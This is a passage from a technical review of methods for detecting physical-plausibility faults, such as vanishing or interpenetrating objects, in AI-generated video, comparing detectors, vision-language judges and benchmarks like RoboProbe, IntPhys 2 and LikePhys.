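Here $X_t$ is the set of the block's reconstructed points, $d(x)$ is a point's distance from the wall (positive on one side and negative on the other), $\ell$ is the height of the bin, and $\tau$ is 0.10. The program ignores points that are closer to the wall than a tenth of the bin's height, because the reconstruction is too rough there. It marks an embedding if both shares are at least 0.10 in three consecutive frames and the block has not cleared the rim.

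For example, if the bin is 20 centimetres tall, the margin is 2 centimetres. Suppose that of 200 points on the block, 120 are more than 2 centimetres in front of the wall, 50 are more than 2 centimetres behind it, and 30 are within the margin. The shares in front and behind are 0.60 and 0.25, so the frame meets the condition. If the block has sunk only 1.5 centimetres into the wall, no point is far enough behind it, and the second share is zero. The margin grows with the height of the static object. For a cabinet 80 centimetres tall it is 8 centimetres, and most of a cup could fall within it. Reconstruction from one camera also covers only visible surfaces, so the test works best when both sides of the wall are in view, for example from above.

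The program uses these measurements to choose which frames to send to Gemini 4 Argon, not to decide whether the clip is faulty. For the block and the bin, it selects up to six frames, from the last safe moment to just after the suspected overlap, and crops them closely. It does the same for the robot's hand and the block. Uncropped frames from the rest of the clip bring the total to 16. The instructions tell Gemini that the close-ups show where to look and don't mean that anything is wrong. The final score is Gemini's estimate of the probability of a penetration, so Gemini can still report an overlap too shallow for the geometric test to detect.

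### How well the scores separate faulty clips from sound ones

Yang and colleagues compare methods by AUROC, the chance that a random faulty clip scores higher than a random fault-free one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two faulty clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and three fault-free clips score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The faulty clip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

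| Method | Persistence | Solidity |
|---|---|---|
| RoboProbe | 0.957 | 0.894 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.919 | 0.781 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.911 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.729 | 0.687 |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.717 | 0.627 |

The three general models in the middle of the table each received 16 evenly spaced frames and a question about the specific fault. The last two rows show smaller models trained to judge generated video. RoboJudge-9B's training data included clips from four of the five generators in this test.

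RoboProbe's lead over Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from 0.017 to 0.058 for persistence and from 0.074 to 0.153 for solidity. Because RoboProbe includes Gemini, the difference measures what the extra evidence adds. For persistence, tracking raises the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.957.

On solidity, the same model's score rises from 0.781 to 0.894 with the same basic question when the frames are chosen using geometry. The close-ups also enlarge the action, and the prompt points the model to them, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the choice of frames.

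RoboProbe also reports when the fault happens, so a person can check it quickly. For solidity, half of its reported times were within 3 frames of an annotator's mark, while Gemini's median error was 10 frames. For persistence, RoboProbe came within 5 frames in 49% of the faulty clips and Gemini in 36%.

RoboProbe's lead over Gemini is smaller on clips from another benchmark, MiraBench. On 70 MiraBench clips of humanoid robots, RoboProbe's AUROC for solidity was 0.787, against 0.736 for Gemini. Only 27 of those clips were faulty, so both numbers are rough. The team did not run a similar test for persistence.

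### What false alarms do to a fault rate

AUROC needs no cut-off, but calculating a fault rate requires choosing a score above which a clip counts as faulty. Yang and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the highest Youden's J on the test clips themselves. These are the percentages of clips that people and RoboProbe marked as faulty.

| Source of the clips | Persistence: people | Persistence: RoboProbe | Solidity: people | Solidity: RoboProbe |
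|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 12.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 29.7 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 13.8 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 32.3 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 28.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 30.4 | 38.5 | 21.6 | 38.4 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 56.2 | 55.8 | 53.1 | 66.4 |
| Real recordings | 0 (assumed) | 12.3 | 0 (assumed) | 10.0 |

Nobody annotated the real recordings, but it is safe to assume no solid object passed through another in them. RoboProbe still flagged 13 of the 130 for solidity and 16 for persistence, while Gemini alone flagged 5 and 1. The extra evidence improves the ranking of clips overall, but at these cut-offs it also produces more false alarms on real footage.

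RoboProbe's solidity rates for generated clips are much too high. It flagged 71 of Cosmos3 Nano's 239 clips, while people marked only 25. If the labels are right, at least 46 of the 71 flags, about two thirds, are false. Some labels may be wrong, since one annotator initially marked 152 clips for solidity and the other 197, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Across all five generators, RoboProbe catches 92% of the labelled penetrations, or about 142 clips, but it flags 284 clips, so about half of its flags are false. By a rough estimate from the published figures, it wrongly flags about 24% of the generated clips without a penetration, more than twice its rate on real recordings. Warped shapes may confuse the reconstruction, or Gemini may mistake some other fault for a penetration. A detector's false alarm rate on real footage can therefore greatly understate its rate on generated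 footage.

If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Suppose a detector catches a share $h$ of the faulty clips and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the sound ones. If it flags a share $F$ of all clips, the true fault rate is

$$r=\frac{F-w}{h-w}$$

With $h = 0.92$ and $w = 0.24$, the solidity rate for Cosmos3 Nano falls from 29.7% to about 8%, close to the 10.5% that people found. For Wan2.2 5B, the formula gives 62%, still well above the 53% that people found. Error rates differ between generators, so a correction that works for one may not work for another.

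The ranking is more dependable than the rates. On the 130 tasks that all five generators shared, RoboProbe's persistence and solidity rates put the generators in the same order as people did. Gemini on its own matched that order for persistence but not for solidity.

All of these results come from robot manipulation. In a typical clip, a robot handles one object whose name is given to the program, and the first frame comes from a real recording. A street with 20 pedestrians would be much harder to track, and nobody has tested RoboProbe on such a scene.

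### Asking a vision-language model directly

A much simpler method is to give the clip to a vision-language model and ask whether anything is wrong. The question must be worded carefully because objects often disappear from view for legitimate reasons. RoboProbe's solidity prompt tells the model that a solid object can become hidden only by going behind something nearer the camera or through a real opening, such as the top of a cup or an open drawer. The persistence prompt tells the model to ignore objects that were behind the robot and then come back into view.

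*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge of this kind to compare 15 systems that generate video with sound from text. One of its five-point scores covers both object permanence and whether occlusion stays consistent over time. Assessing these together makes sense because a ball that disappears may have passed behind a box rather than faded from an empty table. But the score alone doesn't show whether permanence or occlusion went wrong.

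The judge also has to write out its reasons before giving a score, so that people can trace a low score to a particular event. This is useful only if the reasons are right, and in Physion-Eval the models' explanations were often wrong.

Before relying on a judge, researchers should compare it with people on clips like the ones it will score. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives generators a first frame and a prompt for simple experiments, such as falling balls and pendulums, and uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate persistence in the resulting clips from 1 to 5. To validate this judge, the team selected 250 clips from PhyGround, where people had already rated persistence on the same scale. They chose clips whose descriptions and first frames resembled their own scenes.

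Matching the clips is a good idea, because a judge that works on kitchen scenes might fail on pendulums. But Cui and colleagues report only how similar the selected clips are to the benchmark's scenes, not how closely Gemini's persistence ratings match people's. The paper's most prominent validation result, an exact match in 95.3% of videos, is for a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, answering a different kind of question, such as which of two balls lands first.

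The best available evidence about this judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, comes from RoboProbe, where it had an AUROC of 0.829 for persistence. That is well above chance but well below the score of the larger Gemini 4 Argon. The tasks differ, since RoboProbe covered only objects that appear or duplicate.

The PhysQ2QBench judge receives four frames per second, so it can miss an object that disappears for a fifth of a second. The generation prompts also explicitly require objects to persist. One includes an instruction to preserve each ball's colour and identity, without "splitting, merging or replacement". A high score therefore partly reflects how well the generator follows instructions, as with the revised Physics-IQ prompts.

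### A learned score for physical violations

*PHYPROBE* (2026) describes a judge that scores clips without using language. An existing video-recognition network, which the developers left unchanged, turns each clip into numbers, and a small added network turns those into a violation score from 0 to 1. The developers trained the added network on about 371,000 pairs of clips to give the worse clip in each pair a higher score. They also trained it on people's ratings of individual clips, with target scores of 0 for real footage and 1 for clearly impossible clips.

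PhyProbe distinguishes real clips from generated ones about 98% of the time, but this may have little to do with physics, because real and generated clips differ in many ways, as Reka pointed out about Physion-Eval. A better test is to compare two clips generated from the same prompt. PhyProbe's choice of the less physically plausible clip matched people's choice 66.1% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched 70.5%.

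The Spearman correlation between PhyProbe's scores and human ratings is 0.293 on the VideoPhy-2 clips and 0.596 on the VideoFeedback2 clips. The second figure is probably inflated, because the VideoFeedback2 test clips come from the same prompts and generators as some of the training clips. When the developers left VideoFeedback2 out of training, PhyProbe's accuracy on pairs from that set fell from 75.2% to 58.0%.

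People don't agree very well on this kind of question either. Four annotators compared 85 pairs of flawed clips, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. In a study of 30 pairs, they chose which of two scoring schemes better reflected the difference in severity between the clips, and the kappa was only 0.148. RoboProbe's annotators, who answered a specific question about objects appearing, duplicating or vanishing, reached 0.86. The studies used different clips, but the gap suggests that asking about one fault at a time produces much more consistent answers than asking how bad a clip is overall.

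A single score also can't show whether a cup vanished or water moved like jelly. According to *PHYPROBE*, the scorer is less sensitive to very brief events such as a sudden appearance or disappearance, and these are the faults that matter most for persistence. It samples 48 frames and summarises each feature by its average, spread and maximum across them, so an event that lasts one frame can have little effect on the result.

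### Whether these judges understand objects

WROP raises a more fundamental objection to vision-language judges, arguing that they themselves lack basic knowledge about objects and so are a poor choice for judging whether a video generator has it. Physion-Eval's results seem to support this, since the best model had a Youden's J of only 19.1%. For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC is $(1+J)/2$, so this corresponds to about 0.60.

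Results from later in 2026 are far better for persistence. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored above 0.9 on RoboProbe's clips. Newer models are probably one reason, but differences between the tests also favour the later results. Physion-Eval had models judge whether the whole clip was realistic, while RoboProbe had them check for one fault and let them answer with a probability. A model that rates every clip as probably fine would miss every fault on a yes-or-no test, but it can still get a high AUROC if it rates the faulty clips slightly lower.

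An extra cup is easy to detect because it usually stays on the table and appears in many of the 16 frames, whereas a penetration may last only a few frames and cover a small part of the picture. This difference probably explains much of the gap between persistence and solidity. On the clips from Cosmos 2.5, Gemini 4 Argon's AUROC for solidity was 0.562, close to guessing, although only 15 of those clips were faulty.

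For solidity, a poor view of the key moment seems a more convincing explanation than missing knowledge. The prompt includes the rule that two solids can't share space, and the same model did much better once it received close-ups of the right moment. If it didn't understand the rule, the close-ups should have helped less. In Physion-Eval, giving models more frames hardly helped, so choosing the right moment and enlarging it may matter more than the number of frames.

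The objection is still unanswered for hidden objects, which WROP was designed to test. RoboProbe's annotators marked a disappearance only if the object vanished while in view, and the question given to the models left out disappearance. Neither the annotations nor the question covers a scene like the ball under a cup on a turntable, where the judge has to work out where an unseen ball should be. So a model could score 0.919 on RoboProbe's clips and still accept a ball under the wrong cup.

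In a staged scene, testers can avoid the problem by asking the judge whether a ball is under the back cup when the cup lifts. The judge then only has to recognise a ball and a cup.

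## Impossible clips and training on known physics

A finished clip can show that an object vanished, but not why. The generator may have learned nothing about hidden objects, or it may have failed to use what it learned. To find out more, researchers compare a model's responses to possible and impossible videos, or train small generators on scenes whose physics they control. Comparing responses shows which events a model treats as normal, but finding a cause usually requires changing the training or the network.

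### Matched sets of clips

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,416 rendered clips for testing AI models with violation of expectation, a method from infant research. The clips cover four principles: permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity (objects move smoothly, without jumps) and solidity.

Each scene is a set of four clips. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either continues straight or changes course. Continuing straight is impossible if the brick is there, since the ball should hit it, and changing course is impossible if it isn't. Because each movement is possible in one clip and impossible in another, a model that simply favours straight paths gets half the set wrong.

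The researchers asked vision-language models whether each clip was plausible. For models that predict missing or future parts of a video, they measured how far the prediction was from what the clip showed. This error should be larger for the impossible clip in a pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on IntPhys 2 and on the original IntPhys, which has much plainer scenes.

| Tested | What it does | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
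|---|---|---|---|
| People | Judge single clips | – | 96.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicts abstract features of video | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers questions about video | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| V-JEPA | Predicts abstract features of video | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Fills in masked pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | Answers questions about video | – | 53.8 |
| Cosmos-4B | Generates video | 85.4 | 49.4 |

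Guessing would score 50%, and the models' results are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so most of the models did little better than guessing. IntPhys 2 has photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and longer occlusions, and any of these could explain why scores were lower than on the original test.

Cosmos-4B is the only model in the table built to generate video. The other results show how well AI recognises impossible events, which is a different skill. A model can notice when a ball vanishes from a video and still generate clips in which balls vanish. It can also generate a common scene correctly but fail to spot a fault in an unusual one.

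### Locating the violation

*PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find the moment when a clip goes wrong. A program moves a two-second window along the clip, one second at a time. For each window, the model describes what the frames show and what they should show, given a running list of earlier events. Another program rates how well the description of what should happen matches the frames. If a red ball has rolled behind a box, that description might say the ball comes out on the other side, and frames showing an empty table would match it badly. The window with the lowest match is the suspected violation.

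To check the timing, the team marked when the violation occurs in 499 impossible clips from IntPhys 2. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, the suspected interval overlapped the marked one in 77.4% of the clips tested. A simpler method, in which a vision-language model scored each window for violations, reached 38.9% without a record of earlier events and 60.4% with one. But the timing test covers only eight of the 16 scene categories. The eight left out include categories with substantial occlusion, so the test provides little evidence about objects that vanish while hidden.

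PhysTrace, using the model Qwen 3.8, identified the impossible clip in 67.2% of pairs. Asked directly about single clips, Qwen was right 53.5% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 59.8%. Without the record of earlier events, PhysTrace scored only 50.4% on the same pairs, so the gain can't be explained by comparing two clips being easier than judging one.

These scores describe the judge's expectations, not the generator's. To test generators, Yoo and colleagues averaged the latents of a possible clip and its impossible twin in the seconds where the two differ. They then added noise and had six generators finish the clip without a prompt, while a guidance step pulled each result towards the original it was already closer to.

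When the starting point was half noise, human evaluators judged 61% to 70% of the results impossible, depending on the generator. From pure noise, the figure was 47% to 52%, close to chance. The higher rates may come from the averaging, because a blend of a clip with a ball and a clip without one contains a faint ball, which can look impossible whichever outcome the generator favours. In the more informative pure-noise test, none of the six generators clearly favoured the possible outcome, although people do not normally use them without a prompt and under this guidance.

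### Denoising error as a measure of probability

Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, test a generator without having it generate anything. They estimate how probable a given clip is under the distribution that the generator has learned. For this they use the same kind of error that developers minimise in training. They add noise to the clip, have the network predict that noise, and measure how wrong the prediction is:

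$$L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the clip $x$ after adding noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, which the team takes over ten noise levels. The network was trained to make this error small on its training footage, so clips that resemble the footage should have a low error. The error is only a proxy for probability because it gives a bound rather than the exact value.

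The team rendered 12 scenarios in Blender, including falling balls, pendulums, cloth and water, with ten variations of each. Every variation has valid clips and clips with one deliberate violation, all with the same camera, lighting and textures. For variation $r$, with $M_r$ valid clips $x^+$ and $N_r$ invalid clips $x^-$, the program compares every valid clip with every invalid one. The Plausibility Preference Error (PPE) is the share of comparisons that the invalid clip wins or ties, averaged over the $R$ variations:

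$$\text{PPE}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{M_rN_r}\sum_{j=1}^{M_r}\sum_{k=1}^{N_r}\mathbf{1}\left[L(x^+_{r,j})\ge L(x^-_{r,k})\right]$$

Suppose a ball drops and bounces in the valid clip, and the network's errors at three noise levels are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.31, an average of 0.18. In the invalid clip, the ball sinks through the floor, and the errors are 0.09, 0.17 and 0.34, an average of 0.20. The valid clip has the lower error, so the generator passes. If the ball teleports in another invalid clip and the errors average 0.17, the generator fails that comparison. Its PPE over the two comparisons is 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

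The 12 generators tested had average PPEs between 43.6% (Hunyuan) and 60.8% (AnimateDiff), so even the best was only slightly better than guessing. Larger models and models given more frames generally did better.

Each scenario mixes several kinds of violation. The invalid ball drops include colour changes and excessive bounces as well as a ball that sinks through the floor, so the average doesn't measure solidity specifically. Yuan and colleagues also ran nine generators on part of the original IntPhys, which has a separate block for permanence. Hunyuan had a PPE of 30.0% on that block, and the other eight had between 43.3% and 59.2%.

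There is some evidence that PPE relates to what generators produce. People rated clips from the same 12 models for physical consistency, and the ranking from their ratings agreed moderately with the PPE ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.44). The two rankings put about 72% of model pairs in the same order.

### When the simpler clip wins

The denoising error also depends on how complicated a clip looks. An empty table is easier to predict than one with a patterned ball rolling across it. If the ball vanishes, the rest of the clip has less in it, which alone may lower the error.

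Some LikePhys results suggest that something like this happens. When a cube falls onto a pyramid of spheres, the generator Mochi has a PPE of 84.4%. A generator that had learned nothing about the physics should score about 50%, so a strong preference for impossible clips must have another cause. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible interactions may sometimes be visually easier to model.

They also compared PPE with measures of visual quality across the 12 models and found correlations between −0.05 and 0.15, so models with prettier output don't automatically get better scores. This doesn't address the objection about complexity, which concerns the two clips in a pair.

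One remedy is to use sets of four clips, like those in IntPhys 2. Suppose a clip has a basic error of 0.20, a visible ball adds 0.02 for each half of the clip in which it appears, and a violation of object permanence adds 0.01.

| What happens at the screen | Possible? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A ball goes in and comes out | Yes | 0.24 |
| A ball goes in and nothing comes out | No | 0.23 |
| Nothing goes in and a ball comes out | No | 0.23 |
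| Nothing goes in and nothing comes out | Yes | 0.20 |

The impossible clip has the lower error when a ball goes in, because its second half is empty, and the possible clip has the lower error when nothing goes in. The PPE is therefore 50%, the same as for a generator that ignored permanence, even though this generator does respond to the violation.

Adding up the errors separates the two cases. The errors total 0.44 for the possible clips and 0.46 for the impossible ones. Each total includes two halves with a ball, so the difference comes only from the violations. If the generator did not respond to permanence, both totals would be 0.44. In practice the effects may not simply add, but a PPE near 50% is still weak evidence that a generator has learned nothing about permanence.

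### Information that the output does not use

The signal is stronger inside the network. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes running generators backwards, from a test clip to noise, and training a simple classifier on the internal states along the way. For a small Wan model, the classifier distinguished possible from impossible clips with 81% accuracy, averaged over IntPhys and a similar benchmark. The figure for V-JEPA 2 was 71%. The same kind of classifier scored 50% on the compressed video before it entered the denoising network, so the network must make the information readable.

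Even if a signal is readable, the model might not use it to generate video. When the researchers disturbed each layer in turn, the layers where the signal was most readable were not the ones that most affected the physics of the generated video.

*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) offers evidence that such a signal is at least useful. It describes a small checker that uses a generator's internal states to drop unpromising attempts before they finish. With one CogVideoX model, this worked as well as finishing four clips and keeping the best, and took 37% less time. Controls suggest that picture quality doesn't fully explain the signal.

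If a generator contains information about which events are possible, some of its failures may come from not using that information. But the classifiers learned to recognise implausible clips in general. To explain a vanished ball this way, researchers would need to show that the generator still represents that ball after it goes out of view.

### Training on simulated balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) controlled the training data too in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, the study behind the conclusion about "naively scaling" that The Decoder reported. They trained small diffusion generators from scratch on clips of plain coloured shapes moving in two dimensions. The clips showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball thrown sideways. The generators received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and a program measured the balls'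 speeds in the generated frames.

Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the results were almost perfect. For the rolling ball, a model with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 when the program measured the simulator's own clips. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Training on more data didn't reliably reduce errors outside that range. A medium-sized model's error there was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

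Scaling up did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In a separate test, objects such as balls, bars and jars fell and hit one another. Human evaluators judged the generator's clips physically impossible for 67% of unseen combinations after it trained on 6 combinations, and for 10% after it trained on 60. Kang and colleagues credit the greater variety, but the number of training clips also rose tenfold, from 600,000 to 6 million.

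These results partly support both sides of the dispute over Sora. More data made errors rarer when the new scenes recombined familiar ones, but not when a rule had to hold at unfamiliar speeds.

### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators imitated the closest training example and had not learned a general law. They base this on tests with gaps or traps in the training data:

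- If the training balls were all either slow or fast, a ball that started at a medium speed drifted towards one of those speeds.
- After training on fast balls rolling in both directions, the generator sometimes made a slow ball turn around. It didn't do this when all the training balls had rolled the same way.
- After training on red balls and blue squares, the generator turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls, right after the supplied frames. It did so in all 1,400 test cases.

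The last result bears directly on persistence, because an object in plain view changes identity. The generator kept the object's colour but replaced its shape. The team compared other properties in the same way and found that colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. The team suggests that this order may explain why commercial generators have trouble preserving shapes.

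The same mechanism could make objects vanish. If most training clips of a ball passing behind a box ended before the ball came out, the nearest training case would have no ball at the end. But this is a guess, because the experiments didn't test hidden objects. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 456 million parameters, and they learned from a few plain shapes. When a model is trained on internet footage, nobody knows which training case is nearest.

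The study also identifies a limit to learning solidity from pixels. If a ball and a gap differ in width by about one pixel, the picture doesn't show whether the ball fits, so the generator may produce a reasonable-looking clip with the wrong outcome. This could explain some near misses, but not the WROP scene where balls passed through a hole half their width.

### Random seeds and fixed defaults

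In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the nearest-case explanation on three released image-to-video generators. They requested different physical values, such as stronger or weaker gravity, and calculated the value in each video from the object's path. If a generator copies the nearest case, the calculated value should follow the request within the familiar range and stay at the edge of that range when the request goes beyond it, whereas a generator with one fixed default, such as Earth's gravity, should drift back towards that default.

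The results fitted neither pattern. In two of the generators, when the motion was clear enough to measure, the result depended on the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise. For a given seed, CogVideoX gave the thrown ball nearly the same gravity whatever the prompt requested, but changing the seed changed the gravity. DynamiCrafter made balls bounce almost perfectly regardless of the requested bounciness, though only 25% of its clips within the familiar range were measurable.

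This counts against a simple version of the nearest-case explanation, in which the request alone determines which case the generator copies. A generator might still copy a remembered case, with the starting noise determining which one. The tests also differ in that Kang's generators received frames that showed the speed, while CogVideoX received one image and a text description, so it may have failed to translate the words into motion. The rendered scenes are also unlike most training footage.

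The seed also matters in the work by Li and colleagues, who traced errors to the ball's position settling early. With four different seeds, their small Wan model made one correct clip of the bouncing basketball and three faulty ones, in which the ball bounced in mid-air, floated or froze. The counting studies found that the number of objects also settles early.

Li and colleagues then tested their explanation by adjusting the position encoding so that attention weakens less with distance. They report better physics both with and without further training. This intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But the case they examine in detail is a visible ball taking an impossible path, so applying the explanation to objects that vanish behind a screen is an extrapolation.

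### Training on hidden objects

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, directly tested how V-JEPA 2 handles hidden objects. The model's encoder turns visible video into features, and its predictor fills in the features of missing regions. They rendered pairs of scenes that differ only inside a hidden region, where a ball is either still present or gone. They then removed that region from the input and checked which version the predicted features were closer to.

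With the rest of the frame visible, a medium-sized model's prediction matched the scene with the moving ball 92% of the time at the moment the ball disappeared from view, but 0% of the time about a quarter of a second later. The encoder's features indicated with 100% accuracy whether a visible ball was present, so the failure was in prediction rather than perception. When the researchers also hid most of the surroundings, as in the model's original training, its predictions continued to match the scene with the ball for 1.1 seconds, but those of two other versions of the model did not.

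They also tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a generator that predicts video piece by piece instead of denoising it all together. A box closed over a ball and later opened, and the researchers compared the model's probability for a box with the ball to its probability for an empty one. In the control scenes, the ball left the picture just as the box closed. When the box stayed still for about a second, Cosmos gave the ball a higher relative probability than in the control in 97% of scenes. When the box moved, this fell to 53%, and to 23% after two seconds. Seedance similarly showed the ball under the wrong cup on the turntable.

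A weaker control, using scenes that never contained a ball, would have hidden this failure. In that comparison, Cosmos seemed to remember the ball in the moving box too, but it had only learned to predict a ball somewhere in the scene.

Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes of balls in boxes. Before training, it predicted a ball in a moving box in at most 5% of scenes, and afterwards in 100%. But it may have learned a habit of predicting a ball rather than how to keep track of one. In another test, the final frames showed that a hidden ball had gone, yet the trained predictor still often predicted a ball in the gap before those frames. The same doubt applies to the WROP model, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on scenes like those it was tested on.

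The training also raised the model's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without the boxes raised it to 94.3%, so learning about containers can't explain the gain. In all eight held-out clips from one dataset, a version trained on real hands closing over coins distinguished a hand that still held the coin from one that had lost it. Yet two training runs of that version scored 27% and 31% on IntPhys, well below chance. An IntPhys score alone is therefore not enough to establish whether a model can keep track of hidden objects.

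Xie and Alanwar did not train Cosmos or a diffusion generator in this way. A similar experiment on a diffusion generator could vary how often a hidden ball reappears in the training clips, keep everything else the same, and count how many balls vanish in the generated videos.
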